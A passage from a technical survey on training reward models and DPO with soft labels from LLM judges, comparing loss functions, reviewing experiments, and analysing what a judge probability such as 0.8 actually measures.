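Other losses give the same label a different target log-ratio difference, so a developer who knows exactly what a judge's 0.98 means still has to choose a loss that matches that meaning. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared error with a target of 1 / (2β) for every pair, which is 5 at β = 0.1. *C2-DPO* (2025) interprets this as giving every pair the soft label σ(1/2), or 0.62, which happens to be close to the 0.6 that Bai and colleagues used. A soft-label version of IPO multiplies the target by 2p - 1, where p is the label, so labels of 0.8 and 0.98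 have targets of 3.0 and 4.8, compared with 13.9 and 38.9 under DPO.

### Smoothing, geometric averaging and margin matching

Several methods train on soft labels without reading them from a judge's probabilities, or use the probabilities as something other than a target.

Label smoothing replaces every hard label of 1 with 1 - ε. With ε = 0.1, the label becomes 0.9 and the target gap is 2.20. The developer chooses ε, which can be read as a guess at the fraction of wrong labels. DPO with label smoothing is known as conservative DPO. Every pair gets the same target, so smoothing makes labels less extreme but not graded. Clamping labels that are already near 0 or 1 to between 0.4 and 0.6 is equivalent to label smoothing with ε = 0.4.

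Margin matching, the method of Kim and colleagues, computes the label from the difference m between the winner's quality score and the loser's. The label is p = σ(γm), where γ is a constant that they tune on validation data. With γ = 0.5, a response that scores two points higher gets a label of 0.73. The scores are either GPT-4's ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 or the net votes that Reddit users gave each response. The label's log-odds equal γm, so they can be read as a distance in quality, provided that a point represents the same difference in quality everywhere on the scale.

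Geometric averaging does take p from a judge. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, by Furuta and colleagues, uses the judge probabilities of PaLM 2-L, the large PaLM 2 model, averaged over both orders. For a winner A with p of at least 0.5, the method replaces the probability of A in the DPO formula with π(A)^p π(B)^(1-p), and that of B with π(A)^(1-p) π(B)^p. After simplification, the loss is

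-log σ((2p - 1) d)

For any p above 0.5, this loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as it does with a hard label, so no finite gap minimizes it. The factor 2p - 1 makes the gradient smaller, and a pair with p = 0.5 has no effect on training. The soft label therefore acts as a weight on the pair instead of a target for the gap.

For a label of 0.8, ordinary soft-label DPO and geometric averaging have the same gradient magnitude, 0.30, when the gap is zero. At a gap of 1.39, the gradient is zero for ordinary soft-label DPO but still 0.18 for geometric averaging, close to the hard label's 0.20. The two losses also differ on ties, where p = 0.5. Geometric averaging makes no update, while ordinary soft-label DPO moves the gap back toward zero, which Furuta and colleagues consider unnecessary.

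*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the soft label to indicate how far to trust the preference. Its method adds regularization to DPO to guard against errors in the labels. Only soft labels contribute to this regularization, as the method treats hard labels as ground truth.

### Experiments comparing soft and hard labels

Furuta and colleagues directly compared soft and hard labels in 2024. Both came from one judge probability per pair, which they rounded to get the hard label. They trained the smallest PaLM 2 on summaries, helpful and harmless dialogue, and Plasma Plan, a dataset of plans for everyday tasks such as seeing a film. On the popular datasets, most of the judge's labels were between 0.95 and 1. To get more moderate labels, they made new pairs by matching winning responses from the original data with responses from PaLM 2-L. The training sets ranged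 from about 27,000 to 93,000 pairs.

The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's response over one from PaLM 2-L. "Skewed" is a version of Plasma Plan without labels of 0.8 or higher, and "Stairs" is a version in which less confident labels are more common.

| Dataset | Hard-label DPO | Soft-label DPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
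| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, Skewed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plasma Plan, Stairs | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

Soft-label DPO did worse than hard-label DPO on five of the six datasets. The gap was largest where most pairs had moderate labels, even though those are the pairs a graded label should have helped most. Geometric averaging did best on all six, so the probabilities were useful, though more as weights than as targets.

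PaLM 2-L both made the labels and scored the results, so a higher win rate means that this judge picked the trained model's outputs more often. People might not agree with those choices.

Furuta and colleagues explain the failure as a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing good text. On average, the soft-label model was the best of the three at predicting the judge's preferences, including on pairs with responses from models that hadn't supplied training data. Hard-label DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 61.6% on pairs with new responses from GPT-4, and to 66.3% on pairs with new responses from GPT-3.5. But the trained model generates text from its most likely tokens, and a model can reproduce the preference distribution accurately and still have its most likely output in a low-reward region. They demonstrated this in a toy problem with 100 possible actions.

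A simpler explanation is that soft-label training didn't change the model enough. With a moderate label, the loss is lowest at a modest gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, whereas training on a hard label keeps widening that gap for as long as it runs. Soft-label DPO did change the model's probabilities less in these experiments, and a smaller β might have closed part of the difference.

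A 2025 experiment by Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, reported in *Preference-Strength-Aware Self-Improving Alignment with Generative Preference Models*, supports this second explanation. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct compare its own responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000. The model judged each pair in both orders, and they averaged the probabilities of "A" and "B". For each prompt, they sampled five responses and trained on the pair with the most decisive label.

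They measured the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions with a GPT-4 judge. The starting model scored 22.9%. Training with hard labels raised this to 41.7%, but using the raw judge probabilities as soft labels raised it only to 35.7%. When they stretched the probabilities towards 1 before training, the model trained on soft labels scored 43.7%.

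The stretching maps 0.5 to a chosen value η and leaves 1 unchanged. With η = 0.8, a label of 0.6 becomes 0.84 and its target gap rises from 0.41 to 1.66. Zhai and colleagues call this calibration, but the formula doesn't use observed frequencies to adjust the probabilities. Stretching keeps the pairs in the same order and increases all the targets, which was enough to turn a six-point loss against hard labels into a two-point gain. On 805 questions, the two-point gain could be chance. The eight-point difference between raw and stretched labels is less likely to be, and it suggests that the overall size of the labels mattered more than the grading.

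Bai and colleagues saw an improvement when they moved labels towards 0.5, and Zhai and colleagues saw one when they moved labels towards 1. These results are compatible if the first judge's labels were too extreme for the training setup and the second judge's were too close to 0.5. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that a judge's raw probability is already the right target.

Graded labels from ratings did better. Kim and colleagues compared margin matching with hard-label DPO on UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 ratings, and on 55,000 pairs from SHP, a dataset of Reddit responses with user votes. GPT-4 then scored the trained models from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations.

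| Model and training data | Hard-label DPO | Margin matching |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains are small with AI ratings and larger with Reddit votes. Much of the Reddit gain may come from giving less weight to noisy, close pairs. When Kim and colleagues kept hard labels but dropped the SHP pairs with small score differences, Gemma 7B reached 7.08, most of the way to 7.23. Dropping close pairs from UltraFeedback made the model worse.

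They also tested whether less extreme labels help on their own. Label smoothing with ε of 0.1 or 0.2 scored 7.12 on UltraFeedback, below the 7.40 for hard labels and the 7.53 for graded ones. Grading therefore helped here while uniform softening hurt, but clamping suggested the reverse for Constitutional AI. The two setups used different labels and training methods, so neither result necessarily applies to the other.

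Margin matching also improved reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a model prefers the better response, rose from 63.6% to 65.7% for Gemma 2B and from 73.3% to 74.6% for Gemma 7B. Kim and colleagues then used the reward models to pick the best of several responses. For Gemma 2B, the standard reward model was slightly better with 16 or 64 responses, and the margin-matching one was better with 256. One would expect this if hard labels produce exaggerated scores that do damage only when there are many responses to choose from.

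None of these experiments tests the equivalence between soft labels and sampled votes, because the hard label always went to the winner. Liu and colleagues tested it for reward models. They used a reward model with 27 billion parameters as the teacher and converted its reward gaps on 80,000 preference pairs into probabilities. They then trained two small models on either these probabilities or hard labels sampled from them, with five runs each.

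On held-out pairs from the same dataset, soft labels raised accuracy only slightly, from 93.3% to 93.8% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 93.7% to 94.0% for Gemma 2 2B. On RewardBench, which contains different kinds of pairs, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 81.9% for Llama and from 82.4% to 87.0% for Gemma. Labels with only five levels produced most of this gain. The teacher was itself a reward model that gave each response a single score, so its probabilities were exactly consistent with one another, which is not guaranteed for a prompted judge.

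Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found no such benefit when they trained image classifiers on 10,000 pictures that many people had labelled. With the full set of votes, soft labels and sampled labels gave almost the same cross-entropy (lower is better) against the human distribution, 0.510 and 0.505. Majority labels gave 0.728 and label smoothing 0.626. With only five votes per picture, sampled labels did better than soft ones, 0.560 against 0.586, though this comparison used just five pairs of runs.

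Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's sampling method drew a new label for every pass through the data. When they instead kept each sampled label for 50 passes, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. A classifier can memorise a fixed label, and then the noise no longer averages out. If Liu and colleagues drew each hard label only once, that could be why soft labels helped them so much. This implies that sampling one verdict per pair from a judge and reusing it is a poor substitute for keeping the judge's probability.

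Three 2026 papers on text classification report mixed results for soft labels made from human votes. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. The share of implicit cases the model found rose from 0.608 to 0.706 with soft labels, but the training objective also changed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports no significant improvement on hate-speech posts that annotators disagreed about, though the soft-label model was less confident (0.648 compared with 0.710) when it confused hateful posts with merely offensive ones. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels had more effect on which comments the model and annotators agreed about than on how closely they agreed overall.

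## Four things a probability of 0.8 could mean

A label of 0.8 trains a reward model toward a reward gap of 1.39 between responses A and B, however the judge arrived at the 0.8. Whether that target is sensible depends on what the 0.8 measures. It could be how much better A is, how likely A is to be better, how many people would prefer A, or a side effect of how the question was posed. We can't tell which reading is right from a single label, but the readings imply different results when part of the comparison changes.

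### The four readings

On the strength reading, the number measures how much better A is than B. Let u(A) and u(B) be the quality of the two responses by some fixed standard. In the exact version, the judge's log-odds equal k × (u(A) - u(B)), with the same positive constant k for every pair. In a weaker version, the labels only have to rank the quality gaps correctly, so a pair labelled 0.8 has a larger gap than a pair labelled 0.6.

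On the credence reading, 0.8 is the judge's degree of belief, or credence, that A is better than B by a fixed standard. It corresponds to odds of four to one that A is better, but doesn't indicate whether A is slightly or vastly better.

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether token probabilities can reveal a model's credences. One rule they consider divides the probability of "Yes" and its synonyms by the total for "Yes", "No" and their synonyms. The judge probability is calculated by the same rule, using "A" and "B". Keeling and Street reject the rule because it ignores tokens such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the statement. There is no obvious way to combine 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably" into one credence. The probabilities also change when someone rewords the question without changing its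 meaning. Keeling and Street think language models plausibly have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive.

A developer who wants training labels only needs them to be calibrated, whether or not the judge has anything that deserves to be called a belief. Keeling and Street argue that researchers usually mean more than calibration when they talk about a model's confidence, because they want models to be honest about their internal states, and a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

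On the vote-share reading, 0.8 means that eight in ten members of some group would prefer A. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the target as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator from a given population prefers a particular response. If the share is uncertain, the judge's best output is the expected share. A judge should therefore output 0.8 whether it assigns all its probability to an 80% share, or 80% to everyone preferring A and 20% to no one preferring it.

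The judge's probability depends on how the question is worded. Suppose 60% of people prefer A and the judge estimates that share correctly. If the question is which response most people would prefer, the judge should put nearly all its probability on "A", because that is the correct answer. It should give 0.6 only if the question is about one randomly chosen person. The Constitutional AI principle about what a wise and friendly person "would more likely say" has the same form as the question about most people, so even a perfect judge of such people wouldn't output the share of them who favor A.

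*Prompting from the bench* (2025), which studies language models as a guide to the ordinary meaning of words, explicitly assumes a version of the vote-share reading. It treats a token probability as analogous to the result of polling a population. It subtracts the probability of "not covered" from that of "covered" rather than rescaling the two to sum to 1, because a low probability for "covered" doesn't imply a high one for "not covered". The paper then assumes that a difference of 1 means everyone would say "covered" and a difference of 0 means an even split. With probabilities of 0.4 for "covered" and 0.1 for "not covered", this linear rule gives a share of 65%, whereas rescaling gives 80%.

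On the artifact reading, the 0.8 comes from the form of the question, such as the order of the responses or their letter labels. In the pure case, the judge gives the first response 0.8 whatever it contains. Real judges may be influenced by both position and content. Suppose a response gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. If the two influences add on the log-odds scale, content contributes 0.90 in both orders, while position adds 0.49 when the response is first and subtracts 0.49 when it is second.

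The table shows what each reading predicts for a response A with a probability of 0.8 if a developer changes only one thing.

| Change | Strength | Credence | Vote share | Pure artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B gets worse, but the winner is no easier to identify | rises | stays | rises only if some people switch to A | stays |
| The judge sees a reference answer | moves to the new estimate of the gap | usually moves towards 0 or 1 | stays, if the judge already knew the share | stays |
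| The prompt names a different group of people | stays | stays | moves to that group's share | stays, unless the wording itself matters |
| A and B swap places | stays | stays | stays | falls to 0.2 |

Most changes that widen the quality gap by making B worse also make it more obvious which response is better, so the strength and credence readings often predict the same thing.

### Four test cases

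Some pairs of responses make the readings easier to tell apart. The table below omits the pure artifact reading because, in every row, it predicts 0.8 for whichever response comes first.

| Pair | Strength | Credence | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical texts except for one typo | just above 0.5 | near 1 | near 1 if readers notice the typo |
| Two long proofs, one of them wrong, and the judge can't tell which | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
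| Opposite answers to a moral question that divides people evenly | depends on the standard | depends on the standard | 0.5 |
| The same response twice | 0.5 | no defined value | 0.5 |

When two responses differ only by a typo, a judge can be certain that the clean one is better, even though the difference is tiny. If the judge expresses that certainty as a label of 0.99, the loss is minimized at a reward gap of 4.6. If the judge instead assigns a probability of 0.8 that one of two responses is the only one with correct medical advice, the target gap is 1.39, less than a third as large. A developer who reads labels as preference strengths would therefore train the reward model to give more weight to fixing the typo than to getting the medical advice right.

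With the two proofs, the quality gap is large but its direction is unknown. A strength label therefore has to reflect an estimated gap, and equal chances of +10 and -10 average to zero, which corresponds to a label of 0.5. Strength and credence agree here only because the chances are equal. If the judge were 60% sure that A is the correct proof, the credence label would be 0.6, while the expected gap would be 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2, which corresponds to a label of 0.88. The vote share of 0.5 is also ambiguous. It could be the average of two possible unanimous votes, if the voters are experts who can all find the error, or an even split, if the voters are as unsure as the judge.

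In the moral example, one response argues for legalising assisted dying and the other argues against it. A vote share of 0.5 is accurate but, like any vote share, doesn't show how strongly people feel. The strength and credence readings need a standard to judge by, and "better" alone may not supply one. People who believe moral questions have right answers can make sense of a credence of 0.5. Others will deny there is any fact for the judge to be unsure about. Either way, training on 0.5 pushes the reward model to score the two positions equally. A developer might want that as a policy of neutrality, but that would be a decision about how to treat disagreement rather than a measurement of quality.

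When both responses are the same text, "A is better" and "B is better" are both false. A judge should have zero credence in each, which leaves the rescaled probability undefined. A real judge will still put a little probability on each letter. Because the responses are identical, any departure from 0.5 after rescaling must come from the form of the question. That departure directly measures the artifact, but only for ties. The effect could be smaller when one response is clearly better.

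### From a higher probability to a stronger preference

A respectable argument for the strength reading comes from how people choose. When people pick the brighter of two lights or the louder of two sounds, they make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. Similar patterns appear in matters of taste, such as favourite colours. If larger differences lead to more lopsided choices, it seems reasonable to infer a larger difference when choices are more lopsided.

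Economists have studied what this inference requires. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, show that choice frequencies alone reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about the noise in people's choices. Applied to a judge, the argument needs four premises:

1. The verdict comes from comparing a latent (that is, unobserved) value for each response, with noise added to the comparison.
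2. The noise has the same spread for every pair.
3. The noise favours neither side.
4. The latent value is the quality that the developer wants graded.

If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, the judge probability is F(v(A) - v(B)), where v is the latent value and F is a single increasing function with F(0) = 0.5. A higher probability then always means a larger gap in latent value, but recovering the size of the gap requires knowing the shape of F. The training loss assumes that F is logistic, which makes the gap for a label of 0.999 5.0 times as large as the gap for a label of 0.8. If the noise followed a normal distribution instead, the ratio would be 3.7.

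### Noise in a single forward pass

In models of human choice, the noise represents fluctuations in people's attention and tastes, or differences in what people want. But a judge that answers immediately computes its probabilities in one forward pass, meaning one run of the network over the prompt. The same prompt gives the same probabilities every time, apart from tiny numerical differences, so it is hard to see what the noise could represent for such a judge.

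The best reply is that the noise enters when a program samples the verdict. Sampling a token at temperature 1 is equivalent to adding an independent random number to each token's raw score and picking the token with the highest total, if the random numbers come from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. The logit model, a standard model of choice in economics, uses the same noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain in the 2018 working-paper version of "Time Will Tell" that the difference between two such random numbers follows a logistic curve. So if the latent values are the raw scores of "A" and "B", the judge compares them with noise that has the same spread for every pair and favours neither side.

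This makes the first three premises true but trivial. The difference between the two raw scores is the log-odds, so the argument establishes only that a higher probability means higher log-odds. The claim that this difference measures quality depends entirely on the premise about the right latent value.

The developer also controls the spread of this noise by choosing the temperature. Keeling and Street raise the same problem for credences, which should depend on the model's weights and not on a user's settings. They suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the only non-arbitrary choice. Using that temperature fixes the scale but doesn't explain what the scale measures.

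Noise could also mean variation between wordings of the question. A developer could ask about each pair in 20 different ways and measure how much the log-odds change. This would be real variation in the judge's behaviour, but it might not be equally large for every pair.

Another option is to treat the noise as the judge's uncertainty about the quality gap. If the judge estimates the gap as m, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation s, the probability that A is better is Φ(m / s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives the noise a clear meaning, but it turns the judge probability into a credence that A is better. With m = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the probability is 0.98. With m = 5 and s = 6, it is only 0.80, even though the estimated gap is fifty times as large.

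### Whether the noise has the same spread for every pair

Human choices often violate this premise. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a 1969 experiment in which Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates to pick the larger of two rectangles. The inmates were right 85% of the time when the rectangles had similar shapes, but only 67% of the time when the shapes differed more, even though the difference in area was the same. Used as preference labels, these frequencies would give target reward gaps of 1.73 and 0.71.

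He and Natenzon study models in which the probability of choosing i over j is

F((u(i) - u(j)) / d(i, j))

where u is the value of an option and d measures how different the two options are. Options that differ in many ways are harder to compare, so a larger d moves the probability towards 0.5. The typo is an extreme case, since the difference in value is tiny but d is tinier still.

An old example shows what this does to a reward model. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child immediately prefers an identical bicycle with a bell to the plain one, but still can't decide between it and the pony. Suppose the labels are 0.5 for the plain bicycle against the pony, 0.99 for the bicycle with a bell against the plain one, and 0.5 for the bicycle with a bell against the pony. No set of rewards fits all three. If each label counts equally, the best fit gives the bicycle with a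 bell a 68% chance of beating the pony and the plain bicycle a 32% chance. Adding a bell, a small but obvious improvement, changes the predicted winner against the pony, even though the child had no preference in either case.

A developer can test whether the noise is equal without human labels. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.8, equal noise implies that A beats C with probability above 0.8. He and Natenzon's model only requires that probability to be above 0.6. They cite a review that found frequent violations of the stricter condition in human choices. Animals' choices have violated it too. In one experiment, female túngara frogs chose male B over A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%, but B over C in only 69%.

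The strength reading can be defended even if the premise doesn't hold exactly. If the spread varies from pair to pair but is unrelated to the quality gap, higher probabilities still go with larger gaps on average, and training on many pairs might smooth out the rest. This defense is good when all the pairs are about equally easy to compare, but it fails when small differences tend to be obvious and large ones hard to assess, as when a dataset mixes lightly edited copies with responses that take different approaches.

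One could also reply by defining strength of preference as the whole ratio, (u(i) - u(j)) / d(i, j), as He and Natenzon do. By that definition, 0.85 does express a stronger preference than 0.67. But the ratio doesn't measure how much better one response is, so it is a poor basis for a reward that a language model will be trained to maximise.

### Whether the noise favours one side

The noise can favour one response, most obviously because of position bias. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses only partly corrects this, because the noise can also favour a response for its content.

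Suppose a judge compares two computer programs, A and B. It gives an 80% chance that A is better by 1 point and a 20% chance that A has a bug that makes it worse by 5 points. The judge's probability that A is better is 0.8, but A's expected advantage is 0.8 × 1 - 0.2 × 5 = -0.2 points, so B is better on average. A reward model that fits the 0.8 label still gives A the higher score.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give a similar example with a person choosing between a certain payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20. The person's attitude to risk varies between choices. With the distribution they assume, the person takes the certain payment 60% of the time, but the lottery has the higher average utility because the person values it much more than the payment the other 40% of the time. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the person prefers the certain payment.

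A choice frequency measures how often the noisy difference is above zero, but not how far above or below zero it tends to be. The average difference can therefore be positive or negative for any frequency strictly between 0 and 1. If the noise is symmetric, the option chosen more than half the time is the better one. Comparing gap sizes across pairs requires the stronger assumption that the noise has the same distribution in every pair.

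"Time Will Tell" proposes using response times instead of such assumptions. People tend to decide faster when the difference between the options is large. If someone chose program B rarely but very quickly, this would suggest the difference was large whenever it favoured B. But if someone usually chooses A and their choices of B aren't much faster, A has the higher average utility, whatever the shape of the noise. A judge that answers immediately does essentially the same computation for two responses of a given length whether the decision is easy or hard, so its running time doesn't show how large the difference is.

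The best argument for assuming symmetric noise is that many pairs consist of two ordinary responses from the same model, with no reason for the uncertainty to be lopsided. This seems reasonable for summaries but is less convincing for harmlessness labels, where the important cases include responses that usually look slightly better but might contain something dangerous.

### Whether the latent value is the right one

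Even if the judge compares values with well-behaved noise, those values may not be the ones the developer cares about. They might reflect fluency or length, for example. The usual reply is that the prompt states the standard and that judges often agree with people about which response is better. The agreement that Lee and colleagues measured on summaries is good evidence that the judge's latent value is related to quality.

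But a judge can pick the right winners and still be wrong about the gaps in quality between responses. Suppose three responses have qualities of 0, 1 and 8, and the judge's latent values are the cube roots, 0, 1 and 2. The judge would rank the responses perfectly but treat the two steps between them as equal, although the second is seven times as large as the first. To detect this, a developer needs separate evidence of how much better one response is than another, such as graded ratings from people.

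### Pretrained and post-trained judges

The most plausible reading also depends on how the judge was trained. A pretrained model has learned to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Its training loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each token follows a given context. The probability it gives to a verdict letter is therefore a forecast of whether that letter comes next in a document like the prompt.

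If the prompt looks like an exam with an answer key, the model is predicting the correct answer, and its probability should resemble a credence. If the prompt looks like a record of one reader's opinion, the model is predicting that reader's choice, and its probability should resemble a vote share among the people who write such documents. If answer keys in the training text favour certain letters, the probability will reflect that too, which would make it a bad measure of quality even though it predicts text well. Next-token prediction gives no comparable reason to expect the probability to show how much better one response is, because nothing in the training loss favours a probability of 0.55 when the difference is small but obvious.

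In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues gave their pretrained judge a prompt that looked like a multiple-choice exam. Its soft labels are therefore most naturally read as credences, though whoever wrote the solved examples partly set the standard. The labels made with chain of thought may mean something different, because they came from an assistant trained with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for what it writes, which can make its probabilities differ from those the evidence supports. Suppose a judge earns a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the evidence gives A a 60% chance of being correct. Always answering "A" earns 0.6 on average, while answering "A" 60% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Training therefore pushes the probability of "A" towards 1.

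The penalty for moving away from the original model limits this push. If the original model gave A a probability of 0.6 and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the ideal trained model's log-odds for A are 0.41 + (0.6 - 0.4) / 0.1 = 2.41, a probability of 0.92. With β = 0.05, the probability is 0.99. The evidence is the same in all three cases, so 0.6, 0.92 and 0.99 differ only because of training choices.

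The probability would mean something different under a different reward. If the judge were rewarded with the quality of the response it picked, the term added to the log-odds would be the expected quality gap divided by β, and the probability would partly measure strength of preference. Most post-trained models learn from rewards for many kinds of task, and judging may be a small part of that training or absent from it, so the effect on their verdicts can rarely be calculated this way.

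When a post-trained judge reasons before answering, its final probability is usually close to 0 or 1, as Bai and colleagues found. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined judges that could answer "conflicting" when the evidence pointed both ways. In 279 responses, the median probability of the verdict the judge wrote was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. Used as a pairwise label, even the lowest would set a target reward gap of almost 11. In all 57 cases that the paper classes as cherry-picking, "conflicting" wasn't among the 20 most likely tokens. The paper warns that this doesn't show the judge never considered it, since the judge may have decided while reasoning, before the verdict token. If a developer samples the reasoning several times, the share of samples that favour A is closer to what economists mean by a choice frequency, but using it to measure how much better A is still requires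 the same assumptions about noise.

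## Evidence that the probabilities track strength of preference

If a judge's log-odds measure how much better one response is than the other, the probability should move away from 0.5 as the quality gap grows, log-odds from separate comparisons should be additive, and one scale should fit every pair. Researchers have tested all three predictions to some extent, mostly in work on ranking texts or comparing models rather than making training labels.

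### Probabilities and the size of the quality gap

The ideal test would take pairs in which people have rated one text "slightly better" or "much better" than the other, and check whether the judge's probabilities are more extreme for the "much better" pairs. Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) come fairly close in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*. They had small open models compare summaries, dialogue responses, stories and exam questions that already had reference scores. For several of these judges and datasets, they consider it reasonable to assume that the average gap in score rises linearly with the judge's probability, and that the spread around this average is the same at every probability.

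A rising line supports the weaker claim about strength, that the labels rank the quality gaps correctly. But the training loss assumes that the gap grows with the log-odds of the label, which is not a straight line. On a straight line, moving from 0.5 to 0.6 adds as much to the quality gap as moving from 0.89 to 0.99. In log-odds, the first step is 0.41 and the second is 2.50, so a reward model that fitted these labels would exaggerate the gaps in the pairs with the most extreme labels. Part of the mismatch may come from the reference scores, because a rating scale is bounded, unlike log-odds. The line also describes only averages, so a particular pair labeled 0.6 can have a larger quality gap than one labeled 0.9.

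A second piece of evidence is that GPT-5 compared responses more accurately when they differed more in quality. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with a reference quality score for every response. GPT-5 scored the responses one at a time and also compared 7,000 pairs directly, answering A, B or TIE. In 3,662 pairs, its individual scores tied although the reference scores differed. Its direct comparisons of these pairs were 78.5% accurate overall, ranging from 66.3% for small quality gaps to 94.1% for large ones.

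These percentages count written verdicts over many pairs, so they don't establish that the judge's probabilities track strength of preference, though the pattern appears consistent with that. A judge that was wrong on about a third of the small-gap pairs would have the same accuracy even if it put 0.99 on its choice every time. When Landesberg collected token probabilities for 490 pairs, most were above 0.8 or below 0.2.

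Even if the probabilities had matched the accuracy perfectly, the result would support the credence reading just as well, because large differences are usually easier to see. To distinguish the two readings, a researcher would have to hold the size of the difference fixed and vary how easy it is to spot, for example by comparing an obvious typo with an equally trivial mistake that few readers would notice.

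Asking the judge for a graded score doesn't necessarily measure the gap between two responses better. When one response's reference score was 0.10 higher than another's for the same prompt, its GPT-5 score was only 0.018 higher on average, with both scores on a 0-to-1 scale. The correlation between the two scores was 0.27. On a smaller sample of 500 prompts, Landesberg found correlations from 0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.70 for GPT-5.2, so the result depends heavily on the judge.

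### Adding up log-odds

Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.7 to A beating B and 0.8 to B beating C. On the exact strength reading, the log-odds add, which means the odds multiply. Odds of 7 to 3 and 4 to 1 give 28 to 3, so the probability of A beating C should be 0.90. The weaker reading requires only that this probability be above 0.8. A cycle, in which C beats A, violates both readings.

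Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges for additivity and cycles. They had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo compare three models' existing responses to each AlpacaEval question, in both orders, and counted cycles. To measure additivity, they predicted each probability from the other two by adding or subtracting log-odds, then computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the prediction and the judge's actual probability. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, so it is zero if the log-odds add up exactly.

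They repeated this for four sets of three models, which differed in how close the models were in overall ability.

| Gaps between the three models | Cycles, GPT-4 Turbo | Divergence, GPT-4 Turbo | Cycles, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Divergence, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 4.0% | 0.112 | 21.4% | 0.265 |
| Large, then small | 6.0% | 0.134 | 22.5% | 0.259 |
| Small, then large | 4.0% | 0.122 | 22.9% | 0.263 |
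| Both small | 8.5% | 0.143 | 20.9% | 0.263 |

A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced cycles only slightly less often, whichever models it compared, so its probabilities cannot be read as strength of preference.

GPT-4 Turbo ordered the responses consistently for more than 90% of questions, and its cycles were most common when the models were close in quality. We would expect this pattern if its log-odds were roughly the quality gap plus some error, because a small error can reverse a close comparison but not a lopsided one. However, its log-odds were not exactly additive for any of the four sets.

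The divergence is hard to translate into a typical error in the probability. Xu and colleagues also calculate it separately for each presentation order and then average the results, instead of averaging the probabilities first, so position bias inflates it. If a developer averages the labels over both orders, they might add up better than the table suggests.

Position bias doesn't explain every cycle, because some remained on questions where swapping the responses changed none of GPT-4 Turbo's three verdicts. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs. For example, it may prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for completeness. Adding a checklist of criteria to the prompt reduced cycles slightly. Asking the judge to reason first reduced position bias but increased cycles, and letting it declare ties increased both. The two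 judges date from 2023, so newer ones may be more consistent.

The same experiment offers an example that compares whole models. Across all the questions, GPT-4 Turbo as judge gave its own responses an average probability of 0.50 against GPT-4o's, and gave GPT-4o's responses 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus's. Adding the log-odds predicts 0.68 for GPT-4 Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual average was 0.72.

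This is weak evidence about individual labels, because the log-odds of average probabilities can fail to add up even when the log-odds on every question do. For example, suppose model X's log-odds against Y are 2 on one question and -2 on another, and Y's log-odds against Z are -1 and 4. The average probabilities are 0.50 for X against Y and 0.63 for Y against Z. If the log-odds of these averages added up, the average for X against Z would be 0.63. But X's log-odds against Z are 1 and 2, so the average is 0.81.

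### Soft Bradley-Terry ranking

If judge probabilities measure quality gaps even approximately, they should be useful for ranking. Liusie and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model to use them. The ordinary version, hard Bradley-Terry, fits scores that best explain which item won each comparison. Soft Bradley-Terry replaces the wins with the judge's probabilities and minimises the total cross-entropy between those probabilities and the ones the scores imply.

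This is the same loss that trains a reward model on soft labels, except that each response has its own adjustable score instead of one that a network computes from the text. Fitting these scores therefore tests the labels without the complications of training a network.

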